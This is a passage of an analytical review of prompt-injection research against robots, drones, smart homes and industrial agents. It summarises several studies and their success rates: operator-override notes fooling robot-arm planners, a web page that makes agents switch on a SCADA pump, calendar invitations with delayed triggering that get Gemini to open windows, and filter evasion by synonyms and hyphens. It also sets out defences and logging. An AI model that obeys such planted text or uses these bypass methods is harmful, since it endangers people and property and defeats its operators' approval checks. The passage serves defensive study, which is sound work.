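An automated search produced CHAI's signs. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, August 2026) tested plain printed notes with no optimisation. A camera above a table photographed plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a note. The model received the photograph and a command that required it to put a fruit in the blue basket, and returned a plan for a robot arm.

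They wrote 20 attack notes and one harmless one, and combined each with three versions of the command and three arrangements of the table. Ten trials of every combination on three models made 5,670 trials. The attacks succeeded 27.0 per cent of the time on GPT-4o, 29.4 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0 per cent on Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless note never caused an error that counted as a success. There were big differences between types of note (the ranges cover the three commands, in per cent):

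| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic label, such as "common drop zone" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New sorting rule | 0–20 | 0–38 | 0–6 |
| Claim of system, operator or safety authority | 57–80 | 63–80 | 6–13 |
| Contradiction of the command | 20–40 | 23–47 | 5–9 |

A note with a new sorting rule worked only when the operator's command had also stated a rule. The fuller command, which an engineer might expect to be safer, was more vulnerable here because it gave the note a rule to replace.

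The overall rates average strong and weak attacks together, but a real attacker would use only the strong ones. One note, which posed as an operator's override, succeeded 80 per cent of the time on average across the three models. Even if it worked every time on GPT-4o and Gemini, it must have worked at least 40 per cent of the time on Qwen, whose overall rate was 5 per cent. The trials are also not fully independent, because each model faced the same 180 attack situations ten times, at a setting meant to keep its answers nearly constant.

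The models also had to explain their plans, and in 99.9 per cent of successful attacks the explanation mentioned the note. GPT-4o mentioned it in 35 per cent of all trials and complied in 77 per cent of those. Gemini mentioned it more often (52 per cent) but complied in a smaller share of those trials (56 per cent), and Qwen had the lowest figures for both (24 and 21 per cent). Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that noticing a note and deferring to it are separate weaknesses. That seems plausible, but a model can read a note without mentioning it, and because the answer format put the explanation after the chosen item and basket, the model may have been justifying a choice it had already made.

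The team then tried three defences on the same attacks:

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0 | 29.4 | 5.0 |
| Instruction to ignore text in the scene | 6.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Second call to the same model to check the plan | 4.1 | 2.9 | 0 |
| OCR finds all text in the image and covers it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Covering the text worked perfectly, but the notes were large, clear and in a fixed place, and the task required no reading. The depot could not cover the text on delivery papers, which have to be read, and Samarakoon and colleagues give medicine labels and warehouse shelves as similar cases. The checker in the second call sees the same note, so it is not an independent check in the sense used earlier. None of the attacks was adaptive, meaning nobody rewrote the notes to get past a particular defence.

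### False information and orders

The signs in CHAI's driving task told the vehicle what to do, but the landing sign described a dangerous roof as safe, and the tracking sign mislabelled a car. Strictly speaking, the last two are deception rather than prompt injection, because the model does not take them as instructions. CHAI's highest success rate was for tracking, so that result is weak evidence of whether models obey instructions from strangers. Police lettering on a dark car might also fool a human officer, but the experiment had no human comparison.

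Instructions and false information need different defences. A designer can set a rule that no text in the scene may change the mission, and enforce it with software outside the model. No such rule works against false information, because the machine needs facts from its surroundings to do its job. The only remedy is to check the information against other evidence, such as a radio beacon in the real police car or a depth sensor that detects people on the roof.

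A single note can also change a model's plan by making a factual claim, without giving an order. One of the robot-arm notes claimed that a calibration update had disabled the blue basket. GPT-4o changed its plan 89 per cent of the time and Gemini 82 per cent, against 3 per cent for Qwen. An instruction to ignore orders in the scene might not cover such a claim. Under one of the three commands, GPT-4o complied with this note every time, even after the warning to ignore text instructions.

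A single word on a sticker can make a robot misidentify an object. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) put stickers with the name of a wanted object around a simulated home, where a household robot had to find that object and deliver it. The attack targeted CLIP, a model that identifies an object by comparing its picture with written labels. CLIP represents pictures and labels in the same mathematical space, so the word "cup" on a sticker moves the picture closer to the label "cup" whatever the object looks like. The attack succeeded in 40 of the 59 runs in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. The robot stored the false label in its map of the home and kept it after the sticker was out of view.

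The robot's standard object detector was not vulnerable to stickers, so Iranmanesh and Liu changed the software to let CLIP override it. Their result shows what could happen in a robot that relies on CLIP, and that choosing a different detector can remove the problem.

### From a hijacked plan to a physical action

Most of these success rates count wrong answers from a model, so they measure only the chance that a sign hijacks the planner. The chance of the physical action is that number multiplied by the chance that the rest of the system then carries out the bad plan.

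In the robot-arm study, the arm was on the table, but the models planned from still photographs and nothing carried out the plans. In the robot-car test, Burbano and colleagues define success as a collision, but the evaluation they describe consists of photographs from the car and the model's response to each. According to the university, the car was driving itself through the corridors and the signs overrode its navigation. There is no published count of crashes, however, so the 88 per cent is best read as the rate of wrong commands.

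In simulations by Burbano and colleagues, a drone landed on the safe roof in every run without a sign and on the dangerous roof in 92 per cent of runs with one. In some of Iranmanesh and Liu's simulated runs, the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it. These experiments show that an error from misreading a sign can pass through a whole control system if nothing in the system checks for it.

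*Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested printed instructions on a real ground vehicle that sent its camera images to a server, where a model chose the next movement. The instructions succeeded 80 to 98 per cent of the time on six models. This is the closest of the experiments to a hijacked machine on a real road, although a single success rate does not distinguish wrong commands by the model from wrong movements by the vehicle.

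The size of c depends on the kind of action. An ordinary obstacle sensor would probably have stopped the robot car before it hit the parked one, but it would not stop a robot arm from putting a banana in the wrong basket, because that movement is physically safe.

### Angle, distance and light

Ling and colleagues' own figures show that their attack succeeded much less often at wide viewing angles, although they describe it as highly robust to viewing angle. Success on the real vehicle was 67 to 99 per cent from straight ahead, 53 to 82 per cent at 45 degrees, and only 3 to 31 per cent at 60 degrees. Success also fell with distance, from 93 per cent at one metre to 36 per cent at five with GPT-4o. Darkness made less difference, and the attack succeeded 55 to 97 per cent of the time at night.

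Li and colleagues also found, in more than 200 photographs taken through smart glasses, that distance mattered more than light or angle. This is probably because distance shrinks the lettering in the image, so a banner on a roof could work from much further away than a sheet of paper.

Burbano and colleagues tested the effect of rain by adding it to the images with software. GPT-4o's landing result barely changed, and InternVL's success rates rose by about ten points. Rain is unlikely to help a sign, so the increase is more likely noise from a small set of images than a real effect.

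A low success rate from a bad angle offers little protection to a system that processes many frames. Suppose a sign works on 12 per cent of frames, GPT-4o's rate at 60 degrees, and the planner processes ten frames as the vehicle drives past. If the frames were independent, the chance of at least one wrong command would be 1 − 0.88¹⁰, or about 72 per cent. Real frames resemble one another, so the true figure would be lower, and a planner may correct a single mistake on the next frame. But a vehicle driving towards a sign also gets a steadily better view of it.

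### What the attacker has to know

CHAI's attacker knows the system prompt and can practise on the same model, which is realistic for a determined opponent but not for a passer-by. The other studies suggest that an attacker can succeed with much less. Li and colleagues' attacker knows only the type of place, such as a stairway, and has to guess what the wearer will ask. Ling and colleagues' attacker does not know the user's request either, but does know the machine's name, which helps because models follow a sign more readily when it addresses them by name. The attacker in the robot-arm study needed only to see the table and the colours of the baskets to write the notes.

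Keeping the machine's name and system prompt secret would therefore make some attacks harder, but it would not prevent attacks that use a note written as if it came from the operator.

### Older models and newer ones

Every model in these experiments is well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. GPT-4o, which was used in both the CHAI and the robot-arm tests, dates from 2024. In more recent tests, hundreds of injection attempts failed against newer Claude models, but those tests used a coding agent, so they do not show how the models respond to a sign in front of a camera.

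Li and colleagues tested the newest models of the group, and their results do not show steady improvement. Signs that hid a hazard, for example by labelling a stairway as flat ground, succeeded 88 per cent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and never on its successor, Gemini 3 Flash. But the success rate of signs that gave wrong directions rose from 23 to 54 per cent between the two models. The abstract gives the highest real-world success rate as 60 per cent, which conflicts with the detailed results, so the exact figures need some caution.

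Model rankings do not carry over from one study to another either. Qwen3-VL-32B was by far the most resistant planner in the robot-arm study. In the smart-glasses study, a larger model from the same family, Qwen3-VL-235B, was the most vulnerable of twelve, with three types of attack succeeding every time. The models, notes and tasks all differed, so both results may be correct, but an engineer could not use either to choose a safe model for a different machine.

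## Instructions hidden in web pages, messages and sensor data

An attacker can publish a web page or send a message from another country, whereas a sign has to be where the machine's camera can see it. Text in a web page or message also reaches the machine as characters rather than an image, so viewing angle, distance and light make no difference.

### From a web page to a pump

The security blogger veganmosfet, in *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (November 2025), connected a simple agent to a mock SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) application, imitating the software operators use to monitor and control industrial equipment. The application held four values: whether a pump was running, the pump's flow, a tank level and an alarm. The agent could fetch web pages, read local files, and list, read and change the four values.

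The system prompt contained an instruction to prefer safe, read-only commands unless explicitly asked otherwise, and the description of the tool for changing values included a warning that it controlled real industrial equipment. No software checked for permission before a tool call ran.

The attack took four steps:

1. The user asked the agent to fetch or summarise a web page.
2. The fetching tool converted the page to plain text. The attacker's paragraph was transparent in a browser, but the conversion removed the styling, so the model received it like any other paragraph.
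3. The agent's software added the text to the prompt as a tool result and queried the model again.
4. The model's next tool call switched on the pump.

veganmosfet also printed the exact text that one of the models received. Its template puts tool results inside a user's turn, with a second marker to show that they came from a tool. A web page therefore reaches this model in a block labelled as the user's, which probably makes it easier to mistake the page for an order.

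All six models switched on the pump. The same planted text worked on four open models with between 4 and 230 billion parameters (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-Coder-30B, gpt-oss-120b and MiniMax-M2). GPT-4o and GPT-5 each needed a specially written text. GPT-5 took the most effort because it refused to change values without explicit permission until veganmosfet reworded the request.

The text for GPT-4o gave the wrong type of value for the pump's switch, and the model corrected it. This supports Greshake and colleagues' observation that an attacker can leave technical details to the model. However, veganmosfet knew the pump's name in the system, which an outsider would have to guess or get the model to look up.

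The experiment shows that an attack can get from a web page to the pump, but not how often it succeeds. veganmosfet gives no success rates and says that writing a reliable text for GPT-5 would take more time, so the text that succeeded may not have worked consistently. A real pump might also have interlocks, which prevent dangerous operation but would not stop an attacker from running the pump within its safe limits at the wrong time.

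Afterwards, veganmosfet told GPT-5 that it had broken the factory. The model apologised and offered to switch the pump off again, though this would not undo any overflow that had already happened. The blog's advice is to remove every tool that lets an agent write to the SCADA system, and to disable such writes in the SCADA software too. The model could then no longer trigger the effector, so the second of the three conditions for harm would not be met. A read-only agent could still give an operator a false tank level.

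### Calendar invitations and smart homes

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistant, a commercial product, and operated real household devices. They used only their own accounts and homes. The attacker sends the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its title, and the title enters the prompt when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.

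The attack got from the calendar to the windows through Gemini's orchestrator, a central model that plans the work and calls specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Gemini's design should have made this difficult, because these agents cannot call one another and each has a private working context. But the calendar agent has to return the list of events, including the title the attacker wrote, to the orchestrator, which can call every other agent.

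Yair explains in *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026), a later study for his employer, the security firm SafeBreach, that Google's software also stopped an injection from immediately activating an unrelated agent. The team got around this with delayed triggering, a technique Johann Rehberger had already published. The planted title contained an instruction to operate the device only after the user said something common, such as "thanks". When the user asked about the day's events and thanked Gemini for its answer, it opened the windows.

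By then, the latest message in the conversation was the user's, so a check on what had just prompted the action would find a legitimate user. The delay also makes an attack harder to investigate. At the depot, a line in a morning delivery note could make the agent open the gate that afternoon, when the duty officer types a routine reply about something else.

The team opened windows, turned on a boiler and switched on lights through Gemini's mobile app. Their other attacks included streaming video of the user over Zoom, leaking emails and deleting calendar events. They rated the risk from the window attack as critical because someone could photograph the user at home through the open windows. They rated the possibility of a burglar climbing in as severe, one step below critical, and the risks from the boiler and lights as high.

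Nassi and colleagues called the attacks "very likely", but their likelihood score does not include how often Gemini followed the planted instructions, and they published no success rates. The score combines the attacker's equipment, expertise, knowledge, preparation time and opportunity with the amount of user interaction required. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the Zoom attack, notes that a calendar query does not guarantee that the planted text takes effect. Some calendar settings also block invitations from strangers, although one from a former friend or colleague might still get through.

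### Google's fixes and a second attack

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to fix them. On 13 June, Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) listed calendar invites among the places where attackers hide instructions. Google's full statement, published on Nassi, Cohen and Yair's website, describes three main changes. Gemini now needs the user's explicit approval for risky operations, including device control. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier to filter out malicious instructions. It then reran the original attacks, with variations, to test the changes. Google calls the attacks "theoretical" in the statement, although the team had filmed them opening real windows.

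Nassi and colleagues estimated that good defences would reduce the risk of the window attack from critical to medium. They thought an attacker would need advanced AI expertise, a cluster of graphics processors and perhaps several months to get past such defences. Google's defences were not exactly the ones they had in mind, but the estimate still looks optimistic. On 17 August 2025, less than two months after Google had described its fixes to the team, Yair reported a way around them.

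The original form of delayed triggering now failed every time Yair tried it. His new attack arrived in a message notification, for example from WhatsApp or SMS, and made a harmless reply from the user count as approval for an action the user knew nothing about. It could again control windows, boilers and lights. Google confirmed on 14 November 2025 that an improved classifier had mitigated the attack.

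The Hacker News (2026) reported that SafeBreach lists no CVE entry for the flaw. Many organisations use the public CVE catalogue to track vulnerabilities, so anyone who judges a smart assistant by its CVE record would miss this attack, which opened windows.

### RIPA's three channels

Robot software also converts speech and sensor readings into text for the model. In *RIPA*, Dorzhiev (2026) tested attacks on a simulated wheeled robot through printed text, speech and a laser range-finder (LiDAR). The robot ran on ROS 2, a widely used system for passing messages between a robot's programs.

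For the first two channels, the robot was told to go to zone A, and the attacker added text meant to send it to zone B. The model chose a zone, and ordinary software turned the choice into a movement command. Dorzhiev first tested three attack texts on five models, with 100 runs of each. One text simply gave a contrary order, one imitated a system message, and one imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat template. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each text sent the robot to zone B.

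| Model | Counter-order | False system message | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The two models that always resisted a plain counter-order always obeyed the texts that imitated the system's own formatting. Dorzhiev suspects that their training taught them to resist phrases typical of known attacks, but did not test this. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse than the 8-billion one, so size alone does not protect a model. The results can't show a trend with size because most sizes were represented by only one model.

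The models ran at a setting that keeps answers nearly constant, so most of the 100 runs repeated the same result, and 12 of the 15 figures are 0 or 100. The 61 per cent figure understates how often DeepSeek complied, because in 15 of those runs its answer came too late to count. It obeyed the attacker in 61 of the other 85, or 72 per cent.

Dorzhiev tested printed text with five small generated images, four of which contained attacks. The OCR program extracted the wording even from a blurred one. The published results for these images include the transcripts and the filter's decisions but not the robot's movements. They add little to sign experiments such as CHAI, which used realistic scenes.

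*Speech.* A speech synthesiser read out the three attack texts, and the speech recognition program Whisper transcribed them. DeepSeek followed the transcribed instructions in 30, 30 and 29 of 30 runs, and the one failure was a late answer. Whisper garbled the imitation markers, with a word error rate of 92 per cent, yet this version worked more often than the clean text had, so the attack evidently didn't depend on exact formatting. The audio went straight from file to transcription, with no microphone, distance or background noise to interfere.

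Software on the robot divided 360 LiDAR distance readings into eight directions, described each direction as clear or close, and put the descriptions in the system prompt. The attacker sent false readings over the robot's internal network, and all 90 attacks succeeded. DeepSeek turned the robot left when the readings showed an obstacle ahead. It stopped the robot when they showed obstacles all round, or when they showed that only the way ahead was clear.

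The 100 per cent figure is less alarming than it looks. A robot should turn when its readings show an obstacle ahead, so in the first two cases the model responded sensibly to false information. Dorzhiev describes the result as expected, because the system did not check the readings against another source. The attacker also needed access to the internal network, and Dorzhiev points out that someone with that access could bypass the model and send movement commands directly.

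False readings do have one advantage for an attacker, because the logs look normal, showing a robot stopping for an obstacle. ROS 2 has optional authentication and encryption that would keep an outsider from sending either kind of message, but they are turned off in many installations. Turning them on would not stop someone from causing false readings by interfering with the laser itself from outside, an attack Dorzhiev did not test.

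### RIPA's filter

Dorzhiev also built a two-stage filter for the text channels. The first stage uses fixed rules to block any message that mentions both zones, mark messages with suspicious words or formatting, and pass the rest. The second stage sends the marked messages to another language model, which decides whether they are malicious. If that model fails to answer, the filter blocks the message.

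The filter stopped all the known attacks and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless commands. Dorzhiev then wrote 19 disguised attacks and ran each 30 times. The robot obeyed the attacker in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2 per cent. (An earlier test gave 52.6 per cent, but it used a simplified version of the filter.)

All 58 successes came from two of the 19 texts. One used a synonym for a word on the filter's list and succeeded in all 30 trials. The other broke up the words with hyphens and succeeded in 28. An attacker who found either text would use it every time, so the 10.2 per cent success rate reflects Dorzhiev's selection of texts more than an attacker's chances.

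It also overstates the filter's effectiveness. The filter missed five of the 19 texts, of which two succeeded and three failed because the model did not follow them. The second stage never examined the two successful texts because the first stage had already passed them as clean.

The lack of false alarms also depends on the choice of commands, all 20 of which mentioned a single zone. The filter relied heavily on a rule that blocks any message naming both zones. That rule would also block an ordinary order to carry a box from zone A to zone B. Engineers would soon have to relax it at the depot, where most orders involve moving something from one place to another. The filter has no effect on LiDAR data, because that reaches the model by another route.

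### False reports about the surroundings

The LiDAR attack is one case of a more general problem. Many robots give their planner a written description of the surroundings, covering which objects are present, where they are, what the robot can do with them, the stage of the task and whether the last action worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary*, changed entries in this description without changing the user's instruction. For example, a robot told to pick up bread picked up a tomato.

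The tests compared false entries with ordinary injected commands that had the same goals and appeared in the same part of the prompt. They ran in three simulators with three recent models. The table gives the results, as percentages, for the simulator of a home. It counts only tasks that the robot could complete when nobody interfered.

| Model | Command: in the plan | Command: carried out | False entry: in the plan | False entry: carried out |
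|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 88 | 38 | 100 | 48 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 7 | 7 | 48 | 34 |
| Qwen-3.6-Plus | 6 | 5 | 100 | 50 |

Two of the models had almost entirely resisted the injected commands, but false entries changed Qwen's plan every time and GPT-5.6's nearly half the time. The gap between the two kinds of attack was widest in this simulator. In a robot-arm simulator, for example, commands changed DeepSeek's plan 87 per cent of the time and false entries changed it 97 per cent of the time. Still, a good score on a standard prompt injection test doesn't show that a planner will check for false facts. It often has no reason to, since it is supposed to get its facts from the description.

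Averaged across all three simulators, false entries led to the attacker's intended result in 46 to 48 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Many of the altered plans failed because the robot couldn't reach an object or the simulator didn't allow an action. These failures are a poor safeguard, because a more capable robot would probably carry out more of its plans, including the altered ones.

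The attack was much less effective when the false entries contradicted one another. In one test, DeepSeek's rate for the plan fell from 100 to 38 per cent. An attacker who controls only one of several sensors may not be able to avoid such contradictions, so comparing independent sensors should help.

Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker can already alter the description and do not show how, so their figures measure only what happens after that. In a demonstration, a real humanoid robot left its set route and walked towards a computer. The robot did not supply camera images to the planner, so the researchers wrote the description of the room by hand. The test therefore shows that a false description can redirect a real robot, but not that an outsider could have planted it.

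A false report can also stop a machine from completing its task. *When Prompts Control Robots* tested this in a simulated kitchen with a notice claiming that the fridge was leaking and that food should go in the bin. In nine of ten runs, the robot completed neither its own task nor the attacker's.

### Spread between robots that share a prompt

The same study used teams of robots whose observations all went into one prompt. Their job was to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and the attacker wanted them to break a mug and an egg. The experimenters put the attack text into one robot's observations, as though its camera had read a notice, and gave the others clean observations. They ran each arrangement five times with GPT-4o-mini.

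| Team | Robot that received the text | Runs in which another robot did something harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Two robots | First in the prompt | Second robot: 5 of 5 |
| Two robots | Second in the prompt | First robot: 0 of 5 |
| Three robots | First in the prompt | Second robot: 3 of 5; third robot: 3 of 5 |
| Three robots | Third in the prompt | None |

The attack spread only to robots that came later in the prompt. The study's explanation is that the model has already chosen the first robot's action when it reads the second robot's observations, but this can't be right for a single call, because a language model reads the whole prompt before it produces any output. More likely, the model tends to give additional jobs to robots further down the list, which would fit the same results. When both robots received the text, the second averaged 7.2 harmful actions and the first 2.4. The samples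 are small, and a repeat of the first arrangement gave 3 of 5 instead of 5 of 5.

Whatever the cause, the results could mislead an investigator. When the first robot received the text, it mostly carried on with its job while the second did most of the damage. In three of five of these runs, the team also finished putting the food away, so a supervisor who checked only whether the job was done would see a success. From the log, the second robot would appear to be the source of the problem, although its own camera had captured nothing unusual. To trace the attack, an investigator would need provenance labels that show which robot's observations the text came from.

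The study recommends putting robots that handle untrusted input at the end of the list. This would limit the spread of injected instructions but wouldn't protect the robot that reads them. When only the second robot received the instructions, the team carried out just as much of the attacker's goal (80 per cent) and never finished its own job.

A separate model call for each robot worked better. The second robot's harmful actions fell from three runs in five to none, although the first robot still obeyed the text in its own observations. The robots still shared a list of subtasks and a memory, so the experimenters tried twelve rewritten attacks, seven aimed at the list and five at the memory. Only one, which used the memory, made the second robot do anything harmful, by presenting the harmful action as a way to protect the food the robot was carrying. In five runs, this claim entered the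 shared memory every time and appeared in the second robot's stated reasons four times, but the robot acted on it only once, after finishing its own job. Ending each robot's run as soon as its job was done would have prevented that action.

In tests with a single robot, text in the observations was much better at causing short actions than long ones. With the three most effective styles of attack, the robot carried out on average 63 per cent of the two-step goal, but only 15 per cent of a four-step goal, putting a knife in a microwave and closing the door. Text added to the task instruction did better on the four-step goal, at 35 to 60 per cent, because the module that plans ahead reads the instruction but not the observations. The difference between short and long actions gives the depot little protection, because opening its gate takes one tool call.

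### Unitree's humanoid robots

An attacker can also use an agent's tools to take control of the computer it runs on. Qu, Xu and Xiao presented attacks on humanoid robots from Unitree, one of the largest makers of commercial robots, in *Skynet Starter Kit* at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025. They used one spoken or typed sentence to get a robot's built-in agent to run their own code with full administrator rights.

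This was direct prompt injection, since the attacker spoke to the robot as a user would. The distinction between direct and indirect injection matters less for a robot that listens to anyone nearby than for a chatbot, because any passer-by can become a user. The result was also more serious than a bad tool call, because someone with administrator rights no longer needs to manipulate the model and may be able to tamper with any check that runs as ordinary software on the same computer.

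The rest of the presentation was mostly about conventional security flaws. Qu and colleagues broke in through Bluetooth, LoRa (a long-range radio system) and WebRTC (a technology for live video and audio). A flaw in Unitree's cloud service let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet. They also modified the robot's software to unlock movements that Unitree had disabled on cheaper models.

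None of those flaws depends on a language model, so a robot that resisted every prompt injection could still have been taken over. The spoken attack would still have worked if only the conventional flaws had been fixed. Qu and colleagues combined the agent exploit with the cloud flaw to watch the camera video and control the speaker remotely, so an engineer has to consider the two kinds of weakness together.

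### Injection in real attacks

There is much less evidence of attacks by criminals and other hostile groups than of attacks by researchers. In 2025 Nassi and colleagues wrote that companies underestimated the risk partly because few attacks were known outside research. The later unauthorised release of the coding tool Cline was a real attack, but it targeted software rather than a physical system.

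There appears to be no public case of prompt injection causing physical harm. Researchers have used it to operate real devices, including windows, a boiler and a small ground vehicle, but on their own equipment or in controlled tests. The Gemini attacks are the strongest evidence that an outsider could do the same to a stranger's devices, because they worked on an ordinary product and the attacker needed only the victim's email address.

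The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring about the present, since an easy and profitable attack would probably have produced victims by now. It is weaker evidence about military and industrial systems, because few of them have let a language model control an effector for long and their operators often keep incidents secret. An injection may also go unrecognised. If one causes an agent to open a gate for the wrong lorry, the log shows a valid command from a trusted account, and an investigator without the agent's full prompt may attribute the incident to operator or model error.

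## How authorisation steps come to be skipped

The depot agent's system prompt includes an instruction to get the duty officer's approval before opening the vehicle gate. Engineers could also put this rule in an approval tool that the model should call, in the server that carries out gate commands, or in a separate controller between the agent and all its tools. If the rule is in the prompt or the approval tool, the model decides whether it applies, so anything that misleads the model can also disable the rule.

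### Four places for one rule

A rule in the prompt that an officer must approve certain actions is one more piece of text for the model to weigh. Before opening a gate, for example, the model has to recognise that the rule applies, then judge whether the officer has given approval. Both judgements depend on the rest of the prompt, including any text an attacker wrote.

With an approval tool, ordinary software sends the request to the officer and returns the answer, but that software runs only when the model calls it. If the model concludes that a particular opening needs no approval, it can call the gate tool directly, and the gate tool will work without approval. *Takedown* (2025), a study of eight coding agents, found that three of them could let the model decide whether a command needed approval, and that prompt injection could change the decision.

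*ClawGuard* (2026) describes an approval step that does not rely on the model to request approval. Software outside the model intercepts each tool call, applies fixed rules and queues doubtful calls for the user. The agent has to wait, and the software blocks the call if no answer comes in time. An officer might not notice any difference between this design and one in which the model sends the requests, since both put requests on a screen and neither shows the requests that a model failed to send.

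A check in the tool's own server runs on every command that reaches it, but the server has little information about the task. It may receive only a valid credential, a command and a few details. If the gate server opens the gate whenever a command has a field marked "approved", the model still controls whether the gate opens, because the model fills in that field. The server has to look up the officer's approval itself.

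A separate controller can check every tool call against the agent's mission, such as a list of the lorries due at a gate that morning. This fails if the agent can also operate the gate without going through the controller, for example with a forgotten second credential.

| Where the rule is | Who decides whether it applies | What a misled model can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence in the prompt | The model | Ignore the rule or misread it |
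| Approval tool | The model, by calling the tool or not | Act without calling it |
| Tool's own server | The server | Misstate any detail that the server takes on trust |
| Separate controller | The controller | Use a route that bypasses the controller |

Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, describe a trade-off in where to place an authorisation check. The closer a check is to the machine rather than the model, the more power it has to stop an action, but the less information it has about the task. They recommend using several checks together and don't count a prompt as a check.

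### One rule in two places

Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested the same rule in a prompt and in a server, using browser agents that click and type in web pages while logged in as their user. In one scenario, the user asked only for a summary of a page, and a two-sentence note on that page led the agent to grant an outside party access to the user's account. In the other, the user asked the agent to finish setup tasks, and the page supplied an outside address for the account's billing data.

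The unauthorised action succeeded in all 73 attack runs without a defence, on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents attempted it in none of the 92 runs that had a harmless note in the same place.

Hossen then added an instruction to the prompt to treat page text as untrusted and accept only the user's task as authorisation for a grant. On Claude Haiku 4.5, 7 of 10 attacks on account access still succeeded. Only 1 of 10 succeeded on another version of the pages, which labelled the parties more openly. These samples are small, but an engineer who had tested only the second version would have concluded that the instruction worked.

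For the server check, Hossen gave the service a list of exactly what the user's task authorised, fixed before the agent started. The agents were as easy to mislead as before and sent the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs. The service rejected every one, and it allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. The service also checked details such as the account. When the user named one account and the page named another, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted the wrong account in all five runs, and the service rejected each request.

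This is strong evidence that where a rule is placed matters more than how it is worded, although both scenarios were web forms on a test server. The service also received a ready-made list, so it did not have to do the harder task of producing a correct one from an order in ordinary English.

### What the logs show

An agent can fail to get proper approval in at least five ways, and each leaves a different trace.

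| What goes wrong | At the depot | Sign in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never requests approval | The gate opens and the officer hears nothing | A gate command with no earlier request in the approval system |
| The model wrongly concludes that it has approval | Something the agent read claims that the officer agreed | The agent's notes mention an approval that the approval system has no record of |
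| The model classes the action as exempt | The agent treats the opening as a test or an emergency | An exemption for something that normally needs approval, often soon after the agent read outside material |
| Details change after approval | The officer approves one lorry and the gate opens for another | The approved command and the executed command differ |
| The attacker uses valid authority | The officer approves, but the lorry is the attacker's | All the records agree, but the request originated in something the officer didn't write |

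A simple program can search for signs of the first four by looking for mismatches between the approval system's log and the gate's log, if each system keeps its own. Some mismatches will have innocent causes, such as a guard opening the gate by hand. The approval system has to log the exact command that the officer approved, because a later change can't be detected from an entry that reads only "gate request approved". In *Loopjacking*, Kumar (2026) reproduced such changes in released agent products and found that checking for an exact match just before execution blocks them.

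When an attacker uses valid authority, an investigator has no mismatch to find and can only trace the request back to its source, which requires provenance labels. Surapani and colleagues want logs to include the original instruction, the chain of people and agents that passed it on, each tool's inputs and outputs, every check's decision, and the sources that influenced the action. They also want the logs stored where the agent can't alter them, since an attacker who controls the agent could otherwise erase the evidence. Few organisations seem to be close to this. In a 2026 industry survey cited by Surapani and colleagues, only 28 per cent could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. The paper treats such surveys as indicative only, because the organisations behind them may have a commercial interest.

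### A false approval at the depot

Suppose the depot's attacker makes the agent conclude that it already has approval:

1. A driver hands over papers for a lorry that nobody is expecting. Someone has added a line claiming that the duty officer has already cleared it.
2. The OCR software converts the papers to text, which enters the prompt without a provenance label.
3. The model applies its rule. The rule requires approval and the text reports an approval, so the condition appears to be met. The model doesn't call the approval tool.
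4. The model calls the gate tool with the lorry's registration number.
5. The gate server checks the agent's credential and the obstacle sensor, then opens the gate.
6. The agent writes in its shift notes that the lorry entered with the officer's approval, and the next shift's agent reads this as fact.

The model followed the rule in its system prompt but relied on a false premise, so training it to follow the system prompt more strictly might not have helped.

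The approval tool worked correctly, but nothing forced the model to use it. A more precise prompt might have helped, such as one stating that only answers from the approval tool count, but Hossen's instruction was about as explicit and most of the attacks still succeeded.

A check in the gate server would have stopped the lorry at step 5, because the server would have found no approval under that registration number and refused. A separate controller could have done the same at step 4 and also protected the drone. If the depot can make only one change, the gate server is probably the better place for it, because a command that reaches the gate by some other route still has to pass the check there.

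Anyone who compared the shift notes with the approval system's log would discover this attack, because the notes include an approval that is missing from the log. An investigator who read only the notes would blame the officer.

### The 2025 competition

In March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people competed for prizes by making AI agents break their deployment policies, the operator's rules for what an agent may do. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports the results for 22 models in 44 simulated scenarios.

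In the published examples, the policies are sentences in system prompts. One agent, a medical clerk, could look up the records of 100 patients but was told to look up only the current user's. The model supplied the patient number to the lookup tool. If the tool's server had checked that number against the logged-in user's and rejected any mismatch, an attacker could not have obtained other patients' records by persuading the model.

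Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 produced a violation. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of behaviour the organisers targeted. Indirect injection succeeded in 27.1 per cent of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7 per cent. For forbidden actions, the category closest to operating a machine, the figures were 36.8 and 4.2 per cent. These session rates are higher than the 3.4 per cent success rate for individual attempts, presumably because a participant could try several times in one session.

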